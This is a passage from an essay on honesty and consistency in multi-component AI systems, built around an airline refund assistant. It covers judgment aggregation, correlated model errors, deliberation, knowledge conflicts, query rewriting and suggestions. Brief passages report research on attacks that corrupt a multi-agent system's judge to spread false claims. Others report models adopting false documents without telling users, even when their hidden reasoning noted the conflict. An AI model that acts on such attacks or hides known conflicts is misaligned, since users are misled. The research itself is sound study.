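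List and Pettit asked whether some other rule could avoid the dilemma. They considered groups of two or more members judging at least two separate claims and a compound of them, such as "P and Q". They wanted a rule with three properties:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of views that members could hold, provided each member's own views are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
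- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- Systematicity: the result on each claim depends only on the members' votes on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

They also wanted the group's views to meet the same standard as each member's. The group must take a position on every claim, never accept both a claim and its negation, and accept whatever follows from what it has accepted. They proved that no rule can meet all of these requirements.

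Our example proves this for three models. Two models vote that the passenger applied in time, two vote for the "if" claim, and two vote that the airline won't pay. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of votes matters, so the rule must accept all three positions or none. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the rule accepts none, it must accept their opposites: the passenger was late, the "if" claim is false, and the airline will pay. But in the logic that List and Pettit use, the "if" claim is false only when the passenger applied in time and the airline doesn't pay, so the opposites also contradict one another.

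By the theorem, a designer who wants to rule out contradictions in advance has to give something up. This doesn't mean that votes usually end in contradiction. If all three models shared model A's views, for example, there would be no contradiction.

### Ways out, and the reasons a system can give

One option is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. The assistant would tell the passenger that the airline will pay, because the passenger applied in time and the airline pays claims that arrive in time. Most of the models accept each reason, and the reasons justify the answer. But the assistant couldn't truthfully add that most of its models expect the airline to pay, since two of the three expect it not to.

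A vote can even approve something that every voter rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss is bearable. But each employee rejects a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice. A vote on the premises would still approve it. A system of models that voted this way could tell a user something that every model in it disbelieves. If one of those models wrote the reply as a plain assertion, the reply would be dishonest by the speaker standard, even though the system had followed its procedure.

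The second option is to vote only on the conclusion. The assistant says that the airline won't pay, which most of its models believe, but it can't give a reason that most of them accept. Two models think that the passenger applied in time, and only model B thinks that the type of ticket rules out payment. The assistant could truthfully say that two models expect a refusal for different reasons. A passenger deciding whether to appeal would find that more useful than an explanation that most of the models reject.

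A third option is to choose the consistent set of answers nearest to the votes. *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* calls rules of this kind "distance-based procedures" and traces them to research on merging beliefs. A simple version chooses the set that overrules the fewest individual answers. Only four sets of answers to our three questions are consistent. Adopting the views of model A, B or C would overrule four answers, and adopting the remaining set would overrule five, so the designer has to break a three-way tie.

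Whichever set wins, the assistant can give reasons that fit its answer, but most of the models will reject one of its claims. If model C's set wins, the assistant will tell the passenger that the application was late, although two models think it wasn't and no new evidence about the timing has changed their minds. It would be more honest to present the explanation as a compromise.

List and Pettit also discuss giving one member the final say. This produces consistent reasons that at least one model holds, but the other votes no longer matter. The members could instead discuss until their views converge. They don't have to agree on everything, because majority voting gives consistent results if the members can be lined up so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority's views are then exactly those of the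 middle member, so the system can give that member's reasons as its own.

### What agreement is worth

Even a unanimous and consistent vote may be wrong. The usual argument for trusting majorities is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician. It assumes that voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with the same better-than-even chance of being right. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

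For example, if three models are each right 80% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or 51.2%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and with five models this rises to 94.2%. When all three models agree, they are right 98.5% of the time.

Now suppose that one question in ten contains a trap that leads every model to the same wrong answer. On the other questions, each model is right eight times in nine, independently of the other models, so its overall accuracy is still 80%. The majority of three is now right 86.9% of the time, and adding more models cannot raise this above 90%. The accuracy of unanimous answers falls much further, to 86%, because most unanimous mistakes come from the traps.

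The original refund assistant has this problem because its rewriter drops the timing from the question. Three answerers given the same shortened question would probably all answer yes. If the assistant then told the user that three models had confirmed the answer, this would be true, but it would suggest three independent checks when all three had answered the same wrong question.

### How often models make the same mistakes

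Models that receive the right question also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, which answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

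Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A standard formula converts the correlation between their errors into an equivalent number of independent voters:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent voters. Adding models with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

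Kohli calculates that the majority of the nine models would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it was right 72.0% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two votes in a separate test, where the models chose the better of two responses.

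*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* reports a similar pattern among 15 models. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

| Test | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first sentence-pair dataset (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second sentence-pair dataset (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
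| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Comparing voting with the best single model is a little unfair to voting, because we only know which model is best after someone has marked the answers. In Kohli's first test, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the vote was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than picking a judge at random. Voting is a reasonable choice for a developer who can't tell which model to trust.

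In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing among the answers would have beaten every model. Chen (2026) studies this upper limit in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, no method that selects one of the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Across 67 models from 21 providers, β was 5.2% on a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the true figure could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

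Chen also proves that correlations between pairs can't determine β. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, a different pair of models misses each of the first three questions, and all three models answer the fourth correctly. In the other, a different single model misses each of the first three questions, and all three models miss the fourth. In both cases, every model misses two questions and every pair misses one together. Yet a perfect selector would get four questions right in the first case and three in the second. A majority vote would get one right in the first case and three in the second, so a high limit doesn't mean that a vote will come close to it.

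Mixing models from different companies is a common remedy, and Chen found that a diverse group did beat a less diverse one of the same quality. The benefit may be small, however. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 models with downloadable weights and measured false agreement, which is the share of false claims that two models both accept. They express it as

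FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose that each model accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of them. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues found those two average correlations, within and across model families, using one kind of probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity). False agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them.

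Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They present a claim and its opposite separately, such as "the airline accepts late claims" and "the airline does not accept late claims". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. In their example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. They both also accept the true claim in only 6 of those 10, so the test misses 4 shared errors. Training a model to be more consistent could therefore make its mistakes harder to find.

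Agreement among models is evidence that their answer is correct, but much weaker evidence than agreement among independent voters. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the panel overall, whereas nine independent voters who agreed would almost certainly be right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right? (2026)*, which compares GPT and Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, therefore goes too far in concluding that agreement across model families is not itself evidence of correctness.

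One promising approach is to get a second opinion from a different method. In *When Agents Disagree* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five agents diagnosed simulated patients by reasoning from symptoms to diseases. A separate procedure estimated how likely the symptoms would be under each candidate disease, then used Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each disease was. This estimate was often less accurate than the agents' own, but combining it with their answers improved accuracy, especially when the agents disagreed, apparently because the two methods led to sufficiently different mistakes.

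### When models discuss their answers

Discussion could correct errors before a vote, but it also makes the final answers less independent.

The best evidence for discussion comes from *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026). In each of four domains, small groups of models discussed a question and agreed on an estimate. Combining these group estimates was more accurate than pooling many more independent judgments from the same models. Most group members also kept the agreed value when asked privately afterwards, so the improvement carried over to individual answers.

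*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) found a smaller benefit and a new risk. Six agents, built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, with each agent reading its neighbours' previous answers. The groups answered 81.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 79.1% for a single agent, but used six times as much text.

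Jamshidi also measured whether false claims grew or faded as the agents talked, using an amplification factor that is above 1 when the claims grow. Without an attack, the factor was 0.94, so discussion slightly reduced false claims. Under the three kinds of attack in the study, it ranged from 1.12 to 1.45. The worst attack corrupted the system's judge, and the rate at which agents adopted false claims then rose from 16.7% in the first round to 18.1% in the second. That rate fell under the other two kinds of attack.

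Amplification also depended on how the agents were connected. Under attack, it was 1.18 when the agents formed a ring, 1.37 when every agent read every other, and 1.45 when a few highly connected agents passed claims to many others. Jamshidi's defence checked claims against outside evidence, gave less weight to unreliable agents and temporarily excluded the worst. It raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.7% and cut the share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. Checking outside evidence helped more than either of the other measures did alone, as we would expect if agreement among the agents isn't a reliable guide to the truth.

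Discussion can also undo a correct judgment. *The Deliberative Illusion (2026)* took cases that a model judged correctly when it had all the facts, and gave them to groups of agents to discuss. The groups got 19.2% of these cases wrong, partly because relevant facts were lost during the discussion. On contested issues, the group's majority usually matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly, with match rates mostly between 65% and 76%. An observer might think that debate produced such a consensus when it largely repeats the model's initial opinion.

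Ideally, discussion would address the discursive dilemma by bringing the models' reasons into line with their conclusions. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 discussions among five agents on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents were about as respectful as people are and gave reasons about as well. But discussion only slightly increased their "intersubjective consistency", which is roughly the extent to which members who agree about the considerations also agree about what to do. The gains depended on the topic and were concentrated more on practical questions than on ethical ones. A group can therefore discuss a question politely and argue well without settling on shared reasons.

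### How a belief spreads and persists

Larger populations of agents also raise the question of what happens after a false claim has spread. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) first measured how a single agent responds to its peers. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim, and asked it to answer ADOPT or DECLINE.

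The agent's chance of adopting the claim rose steeply once enough peers had accepted it. When the claimed temperature was plausible, three expert peers were enough to make adoption more likely than not, but it took more than nine unreliable peers to do the same. With enough support, the agent adopted implausible temperatures too. An agent instructed to be credulous adopted the claim after a single peer had accepted it, while one instructed to be highly sceptical never did.

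Banerjee and Moghaddas then connected 30 such agents in a network, where each responded to the share of its neighbours that held the belief. In borderline conditions, the belief reached 67% of agents on average when connected agents tended to have neighbours in common, but only 43% when the connections were mostly random. This kind of spread requires agents to hear the same claim from several sources, which tightly knit groups allow.

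One experiment tested whether a consensus would last by letting agents abandon the belief as well as adopt it. The researchers added a growing number of "zealots", agents that always held the belief, until the whole population accepted it, and then gradually reduced the number of zealots to zero. The population needed a substantial number of zealots to reach consensus, but the consensus remained after they were gone.

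The gap between the way up and the way down was largest for the least plausible claims. On a scale where zero means no gap, it was 0.067 for plausible temperatures and 0.252 for implausible ones. A second small model, Mistral-7B, showed no gap for plausible claims and a gap of 0.248 for implausible ones. Claims about commuting times gave similar results.

These are small models, and answering ADOPT is weak evidence of belief. The agents also had no way to check the claim, and the experiment removed the pressure to believe it without offering evidence against it. A correction from a trusted source might work better. Still, if an airline removed a false fare rule from its search index, agents that had already repeated the rule to one another might keep relying on it.

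## What retrievers, rewriters and suggesters add to an answer

Removing a false fare rule from a search index doesn't remove it from a model that learned the rule in training. The refund assistant's answerer therefore has two sources for a reply, its training and the documents it receives, and they can disagree. The components around it can also add claims. A rewriter can produce a query that treats as fact something the user only asked about, and a suggester can imply that the system can answer a question when it can't.

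### When training and documents disagree

Researchers call this kind of disagreement a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds:

- context-memory conflict, where the supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training;
- inter-context conflict, where the supplied documents contradict one another;
- intra-memory conflict, where what the model learned is itself inconsistent, so that its answer changes with the wording of the question.

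*ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that retrievers return contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous. A model can also have learned both an old fact and its replacement. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases where four models gave the outdated fact although tests showed that they had learned the newer one. When the prompt started with a date, the models gave the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases.

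When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, which one the model follows depends largely on how convincing the document is. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which researchers swapped names in passages, and models tended to ignore the change and answer from training. By 2024, other researchers had shown that this happened because the swaps were crude, and that models readily followed a false passage if it was coherent. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a benchmark called ClashEval, in which models replaced their own correct answer with an incorrect retrieved one more than 60% of the time, though less often when the error was implausible.

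Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether newer models at least tell the user about the conflict. They sampled 150 exam questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept the 86 that each of their five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. Another model then wrote a plausible document supporting a wrong answer to each question. The researchers put this document directly in the prompt, so retrieval failures could not affect the answers.

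In a multiple-choice test that used these documents and two older sets of questions, the models mostly chose the document's answer. They did so less in one of the older sets, where the documents were openly counterfactual. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of responses pointed it out. Worryingly, the models were least likely to warn users about the psychology documents, which misled the models most often.

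Luo and colleagues distinguish "silent adoption", where a model follows the document without registering a conflict, from "flagged adoption", where it points out the conflict but follows the document anyway. Silent adoption was more common. But Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their explanation to the user. Many chat products hide that reasoning, so their users would not see that the model had noted a conflict.

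By the speaker standard, a model that repeats the document's claim is dishonest only if it still judges the claim false. If it notices the conflict, accepts the document's claim and doesn't mention the disagreement, it says what it believes but leaves out a reason for doubt that the user would want to know.

The researchers also gave the models realistic tasks, from updating a personal blog to drafting an official leaflet, with a false document attached. They expected a careful model to refuse more often and flag more conflicts when the stakes were higher. None of the five models did so in every comparison. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to refuse high-stakes tasks, while GPT-5.4 more often did the task and corrected the error. Either response is better than repeating the error, but only a correction would tell a passenger the right rule.

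### Why no fixed rule settles the conflict

A developer could tell the answerer always to trust the documents, or always to trust its training. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show why any such rule works well in some settings and badly in others. They give a system 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If π is the share of cases in which the documents are right, the average score of a fixed rule is

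S(π) = πS(1) + (1 − π)S(0)

where S(1) is its average score when the documents are right and S(0) its average when they are wrong. This is a straight line, so a rule that does well at one end and badly at the other can't escape the trade-off.

If the refund assistant's documents are right 95% of the time, an answerer that always follows them scores 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90. If a faulty update leaves only 30% of them right, the same rule scores −0.40. An answerer that ignores the documents and is right 60% of the time from training alone scores 0.20 in both cases. The airline should therefore follow the documents before the faulty update and ignore them after it, but it needs some idea of how reliable they are to choose correctly.

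Measuring how strongly a model's own knowledge disagrees with the retrieved documents doesn't show which is wrong, because the disagreement can be equally large either way. Pham Van and Tran tested AdaCAD, a method that gives the documents more weight as the disagreement grows. They took questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly without documents and gave it false documents. The unmodified model then answered wrongly 19.9% of the time, and with AdaCAD this rose to 69.7%. When the documents were right, however, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method tested.

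In the same experiments, when the supplied facts were wrong, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B correctly answered only 8.2% of the questions it could answer unaided, and Llama-3.1-8B only 12.0%, even though their instructions allowed them to use their own knowledge. Llama mostly declined to answer instead of repeating the error. The multiple-choice test by Luo and colleagues gave models less opportunity to decline, which may be one reason they adopted so many false answers.

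Pham Van and Tran had the models write notes from memory about the supplied facts before answering, which raised the share of right answers to 67.0% for Qwen and 32.2% for Llama. Their full system also estimates how reliable each note is, shows the reader both sources' answers, and has a setting for the documents' expected reliability. It beat the best existing method by up to 26 points on mixtures of right and wrong contexts. In that test, though, the researchers set the expected reliability to its true value, which an airline could only estimate. The gains also disappeared where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Models will often lack knowledge of one airline's fare rules, so the airline would do better to keep its policy page correct than to rely on the answerer to detect mistakes.

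### Asking the same question in different words

A system's belief should stay the same when a question is reworded, but in a pipeline, rewording can change the answer in two ways. The retriever may return different documents, or the answerer may respond differently to the same ones. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, measures these effects separately and introduces a training method, Con-RAG, to reduce them.

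The study takes several wordings of one question and computes three figures:

- Retriever consistency is the overlap between the documents that two wordings retrieve, averaged over all pairs of wordings. The overlap is the number of documents in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of five that share three documents score 3/7, or 0.43.
- Generator consistency is the similarity of the answers when every wording comes with the same documents.
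- End-to-end consistency is the similarity of the answers when each wording retrieves its own documents.

Con-RAG trains only the answerer. For each question, the model writes *g* answers to each of *n* wordings. The reward for answer *j* to wording *i* is its average similarity to the answers for all the other wordings:

r_ij = [1 / ((n − 1)g)] Σ_{u≠i} Σ_m sim(o_ij, o_um)

Here o_ij is the answer being rewarded, and o_um is answer *m* to a different wording *u*. With six wordings and four answers to each, every answer could be compared with 20 answers to other wordings. To save computation, the researchers compared it with only three, one from each of three other wordings. During training, they measured similarity by shared words and short phrases. For questions with short factual answers, they also rewarded the model for accuracy.

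The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B before and after training. A separate language model judged whether two answers conveyed the same information. For the first four datasets, accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the reference answer. For the last two, which have longer answers, it is the share that a language model judged correct.

| Dataset | Retriever consistency (%) | Generator consistency (%) | End-to-end consistency (%) | Accuracy (%) |
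|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5 | 88.5 → 93.0 | 77.8 → 91.3 | 56 → 77 |
| HotpotQA | 46.0 | 71.9 → 88.2 | 62.5 → 73.6 | 37 → 45 |
| MuSiQue | 36.6 | 69.7 → 92.7 | 48.2 → 72.3 | 8 → 23 |
| 2Wiki | 52.4 | 76.4 → 95.5 | 65.5 → 77.8 | 28 → 39 |
| ELI5 | 27.1 | 74.2 → 80.8 | 62.8 → 72.7 | 74 → 78 |
| Natural Questions | 38.9 | 68.2 → 75.5 | 53.2 → 59.3 | 61 → 59 |

Before training, both components contributed to the inconsistency. The retriever often returned different documents for different wordings of the same question, and answers still varied even when the documents were the same. Training made the answers more consistent on every dataset, and accuracy fell only on Natural Questions, by two points.

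But training the answerer didn't stop changes in retrieval from affecting its answers. The gap between generator and end-to-end consistency roughly shows how much the changing documents matter. Training cut this gap from 10.7 points to 1.7 on TriviaQA, but the gap grew from 9.4 to 14.6 on HotpotQA and from 10.9 to 17.7 on 2Wiki. HotpotQA and 2Wiki both include questions that require combining facts from several documents, and an answerer can't give the same answer twice if one set of documents lacks a fact it needs.

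Consistency across wordings also isn't evidence that the system has understood the question. If the refund assistant's rewriter turned every question about bereavement fares into "Can I claim the bereavement fare?", the assistant would retrieve the same documents and answer "yes" each time. It would score perfectly on all three measures while ignoring when the passenger planned to apply.

### Two answers on one page

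Some products show users answers from more than one component at once. A Google results page may contain both an AI Overview, which a language model writes from several web pages, and a Featured Snippet, an extract from a single page. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, checked whether the two agreed about pregnancy and baby care.

The researchers selected 1,037 well-formed questions on these subjects from a public collection of real Bing searches. They then added 157 yes-or-no questions, each written in neutral, positive and negative forms, for another 471. In April 2025 their software searched Google for all 1,508 questions from a New York address, without logging in. An AI Overview appeared for 84% of the questions and a Featured Snippet for 32.5%. Both appeared for 322 questions, and the researchers compared the two answers on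 these pages by hand.

The paper counted 32.3% of pairs as inconsistent, which its abstract gives as 33%. The share rose to 40.7% when the comparison used only the text that Google had highlighted, as a hurried reader might.

| Type of inconsistency | Full answers | Highlighted text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct opposites | 1.8% | 2.6% | Feta cheese is unsafe in pregnancy, or is among the safe dairy foods |
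| Different numbers | 18.7% | 23.2% | Baby acne clears up in weeks or months, or in days to a couple of weeks |
| Other mismatches | 11.8% | 14.9% | Ice cream is fine if pasteurised and free of raw egg, or is fine like other sugary treats |

This definition of inconsistency is broader than logical incoherence. Only 1.8% of the pairs, or about six pages, were direct opposites. In some other pairs, both answers could be true. For example, one answer said most babies can start eating cereal at around six months, and the other said babies can eat infant cereals by seven or eight months. When the question was how to "bring up" a newborn, the overview discussed raising a child and the snippet explained how to lift one. The audit therefore doesn't show that a third of these pages contradict themselves in the strict sense.

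The looser mismatches can still do harm. The two answers about ice cream don't contradict each other, but a reader who sees only the second will miss the warning about raw egg. The refund assistant's reply that "you can claim the bereavement fare" also leaves out the condition that matters. A measure of logical coherence would not detect these omissions, so the broader definition is useful for judging whether a page is safe to rely on.

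Google may already withhold some of the worse overviews. Hu and colleagues found 157 overviews that were in the code of results pages but not displayed. When a page also had a snippet, 31% of the hidden overviews agreed with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. The hidden overviews were also less relevant and often concerned abortion or vaccines, so the difference in agreement doesn't show that Google checks overviews against snippets.

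The audit covers one topic, in English, over two days in 2025, and Google may have changed both features since. It is still direct evidence that two components of a widely used product can give a user different advice on the same page. Like Jake Moffatt, that user has no obvious reason to trust one text over the other.

### What a query can take for granted

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted instead of asserting. "When did the airline stop accepting late claims?" presupposes that the airline once accepted them and no longer does. Someone who answers "in March" has accepted both points, and even someone who says "I don't know" has left them unchallenged. To reject a presupposition, you have to say that the question rests on a mistake instead of answering it.

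A rewriter can introduce a presupposition without stating anything false. Suppose that it turns our user's question, "Can I fly now and claim the bereavement fare later?", into one of these queries:

- "bereavement fare application deadline"
- "how to claim the bereavement fare after travel"

The deadline query leaves the user's question open. The other query presupposes that passengers can claim after travelling, so a retriever that looks for similar text will favour pages about making a claim and may rank the refund form above the policy page. If the answerer sees the rewritten query but not the original, it will receive a question that assumes the answer and a document that seems to confirm it.

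Wording can also suggest an answer without presupposing it. Hu and colleagues tested this by asking Google whether various things were safe and whether they were unsafe. Across the 118 questions for which every version produced an AI Overview, they found no statistically significant link between the tone of the question and the tone of the overview (*p* = 0.08). This is reassuring, but asking whether feta is unsafe leaves both answers open, so it is a milder test than a query that presupposes one of them. The wording did affect which components appeared. Negative questions produced a Featured Snippet 48% of the time, compared with 25% for neutral ones.

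Rewriting a user's message risks adding presuppositions, but on average it helps retrieval considerably. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) tested four retrievers on conversations written by people, searching either with the user's latest message alone or with a version that a language model had rewritten using the earlier conversation. Rewriting improved every retriever. With the best one, the share of relevant passages among the first five results rose from 0.40 to 0.49. The gain was largest for messages that made no sense without the earlier conversation (0.39 to 0.52), but messages that were clear by themselves also benefited (0.40 to 0.46).

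These averages don't show how often a rewrite dropped or added something important. The study also found that when a question was too vague to have one clear meaning, the answering models tended to pick a plausible interpretation and answer it, even though they were instructed to ask for clarification. A rewriter that made similar assumptions would be harder to catch, because users usually don't see the rewritten query.

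### Losses from rephrasing and losses from conversation

Rephrasing can affect an answer even when no information disappears. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, separated this effect from the difficulty of following a conversation. They took 750 questions that require combining several facts and had a language model split each into clues, which they checked by hand. They then compared three ways of presenting the same question:

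- Full: the original question in one message.
- Concatenated: all the clues as a list in one message.
- Sharded: one clue per message, with a new search and a new reply after each.

In the refund assistant's case, the full version would be the user's original question. The concatenated version might read "I have a question about the bereavement fare. I want to fly first. I would apply afterwards." In the sharded version, the user would send these three sentences one at a time.

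The difference between the full and concatenated scores measures the loss from rephrasing, and the difference between the concatenated and sharded scores measures the further effect of spreading the clues over a conversation. These two differences add up to the total loss. Handa and Azad scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct answer. They simulated 1.5 million conversations across ten language models, seven retrieval methods and a setting with no retrieval.

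When the retriever searched with all of the user's messages so far, the average score fell by 5.1 points from full to sharded, a relative loss of 11.7%. When it searched with only the latest message, the loss was 7.1 points, or 16.3%. The first of these losses breaks down very differently for different retrievers:

| Retrieval method | Loss from rephrasing | Further loss from conversation | Total loss |
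|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Vector search | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No retrieval | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

A negative number means that spreading out the clues recovered part of the earlier loss. This happened with keyword and vector search because each message triggered a new search, giving the retriever another chance to find what it had missed. HippoRAG first uses a language model to pick out the names in a question, then searches a network of linked facts. The names stay the same when the question is rephrased, which probably explains why HippoRAG lost so little at that stage.

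Finding the right documents didn't guarantee a good answer. When both the full and the sharded versions retrieved every document they needed, the sharded version scored 11.6 points lower. The models had the evidence but failed to combine pieces that arrived at different times. The simulation may understate the problem, because it counted the best answer in each conversation, and a real user might act on an earlier, worse one.

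Handa and Azad deliberately used no learned rewriter, so their "loss from rephrasing" does not measure what rewriters do. A rewriter might reduce the loss by turning a list of clues back into a single clear question, and Rosenthal and colleagues' results suggest that this often works. But the experiment does show that retrieval can be sensitive to wording even when every detail is still there. An airline that fixed its rewriter to keep the timing would therefore still need to check that the new queries find the policy page.

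### Whether the system can answer what it suggests

If an assistant displays a suggested question such as "Which documents do I need after my trip?", the user can reasonably expect that clicking on it will produce a useful answer. The suggester may have no basis for creating that expectation, since it can generate a fluent question without information about what the other components can do.

Spaeh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning*, studied this problem in business assistants that answer questions by calling software tools. They sort questions into three categories:

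- No workflow: the assistant has no sequence of tool calls that could answer the question, for example because the question is about orders and the assistant has access only to invoices.
- No knowledge: the assistant can run the right steps, but the data contain nothing relevant, as when a user mistypes a year as 2042.
- Answerable: the assistant understands the question and gives a meaningful answer.

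The researchers ran questions from real user logs through three assistants, and a language model classified each result. Many of the questions came from users of related assistants with different tools, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary user's question fails.

| Assistant | No workflow | No knowledge | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices, without a calculation tool | 1,413 | 225 | 391 |
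| Invoices, with a calculation tool | 1,295 | 246 | 488 |
| Orders | 384 | 1,322 | 1,096 |

The invoice assistant could answer 19% of its 2,029 questions without the calculation tool and 24% with it. The orders assistant could answer about 39%. (The three counts for the orders assistant add up to 2,802, slightly more than the 2,766 questions the paper reports.) Whether a question is answerable therefore depends on the whole system, and one assistant might be able to answer a suggested question that another can't.

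When an assistant fails to answer a question, the method of Spaeh and colleagues suggests a similar one that it should be able to answer. The method first replaces values with placeholders, so that "September 2021" becomes "[timespan]". It then finds up to five similar questions that the assistant has answered and five that it could not, each with an explanation. A language model uses these examples to write a new question, then fills in the placeholders with values likely to work. For instance, an assistant that couldn't calculate how many days late payments were on average might offer to count the late invoices instead.

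On all three assistants, the new method produced more answerable suggestions than giving the language model the same fixed examples or reusing the most similar question that had worked before. Reused questions sometimes failed, which means that an assistant that answered a question yesterday may not be able to answer a similar one today. The new method improved quickly and worked well with about 500 past questions.

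A suggester can misjudge the answerer even when both are the same model. *Reverse Question Answering* (Balepur, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gave 16 models an answer, asked each for a matching question, and then had each model answer its own question. Given the answer 488, GPT-4 asked for the sum of the first eight prime numbers, then correctly answered that question with 77. The models were much more reliable when the answer was a name or a phrase instead of a number. These models are old now, but the method is still a sensible check. A system could answer each suggested question privately and show only those that lead to a useful reply.

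The refund assistant's suggestion would probably pass that check. "Which documents do I need after my trip?" would lead the retriever to the refund form, and the answerer could reply that the passenger needs a ticket and proof of the death. The question is answerable under Spaeh and colleagues' classification, which doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. But the question presupposes that passengers can apply after their trip, and a direct answer would confirm this false belief.

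Clicking on the suggestion would make matters worse, because the suggester's question would enter the pipeline as the user's own words. Nothing would indicate to the rewriter or the answerer that the assumption had come from another component. If the retriever searched with the whole conversation, the assumption would also influence every later search.

To catch the error, the airline would have to check whether the question's assumptions are true, as well as whether the assistant can answer it. The suggester could state the presupposition as a plain claim, "passengers can apply for the bereavement fare after their trip", and compare it with the policy page before showing the question. It would also need access to that page, because it currently receives only the user's words and the answer. It could then suggest "How do I apply before I fly?", which the assistant can answer and which contains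 no false assumption.

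## Knowledge lost between agents

The suggester can't check its question against the policy page without information that another component already has. The refund assistant's original mistake had a similar cause. The rewriter had the user's plan and the answerer had the rule, but no component had both.

### What a group knows together

This situation is called distributed knowledge in epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge. Halpern and Moses (1990) say in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that a group has distributed knowledge of a claim if someone who knew everything its members know would also know the claim, even if no member knows it.

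Halpern and Moses also define stronger kinds of group knowledge. Suppose that the rewriter and the answerer could send each other messages, and take the claim that the user's plan will fail:

- Distributed knowledge: the rewriter knows the plan and the answerer knows the rule. The claim follows from the two facts together, but neither component knows it.
- Someone knows: the rewriter tells the answerer about the plan, and the answerer works out that it will fail.
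- Everyone knows: the answerer sends its conclusion to the rewriter. Both now know that the plan will fail, but the answerer can't be sure that its message arrived.
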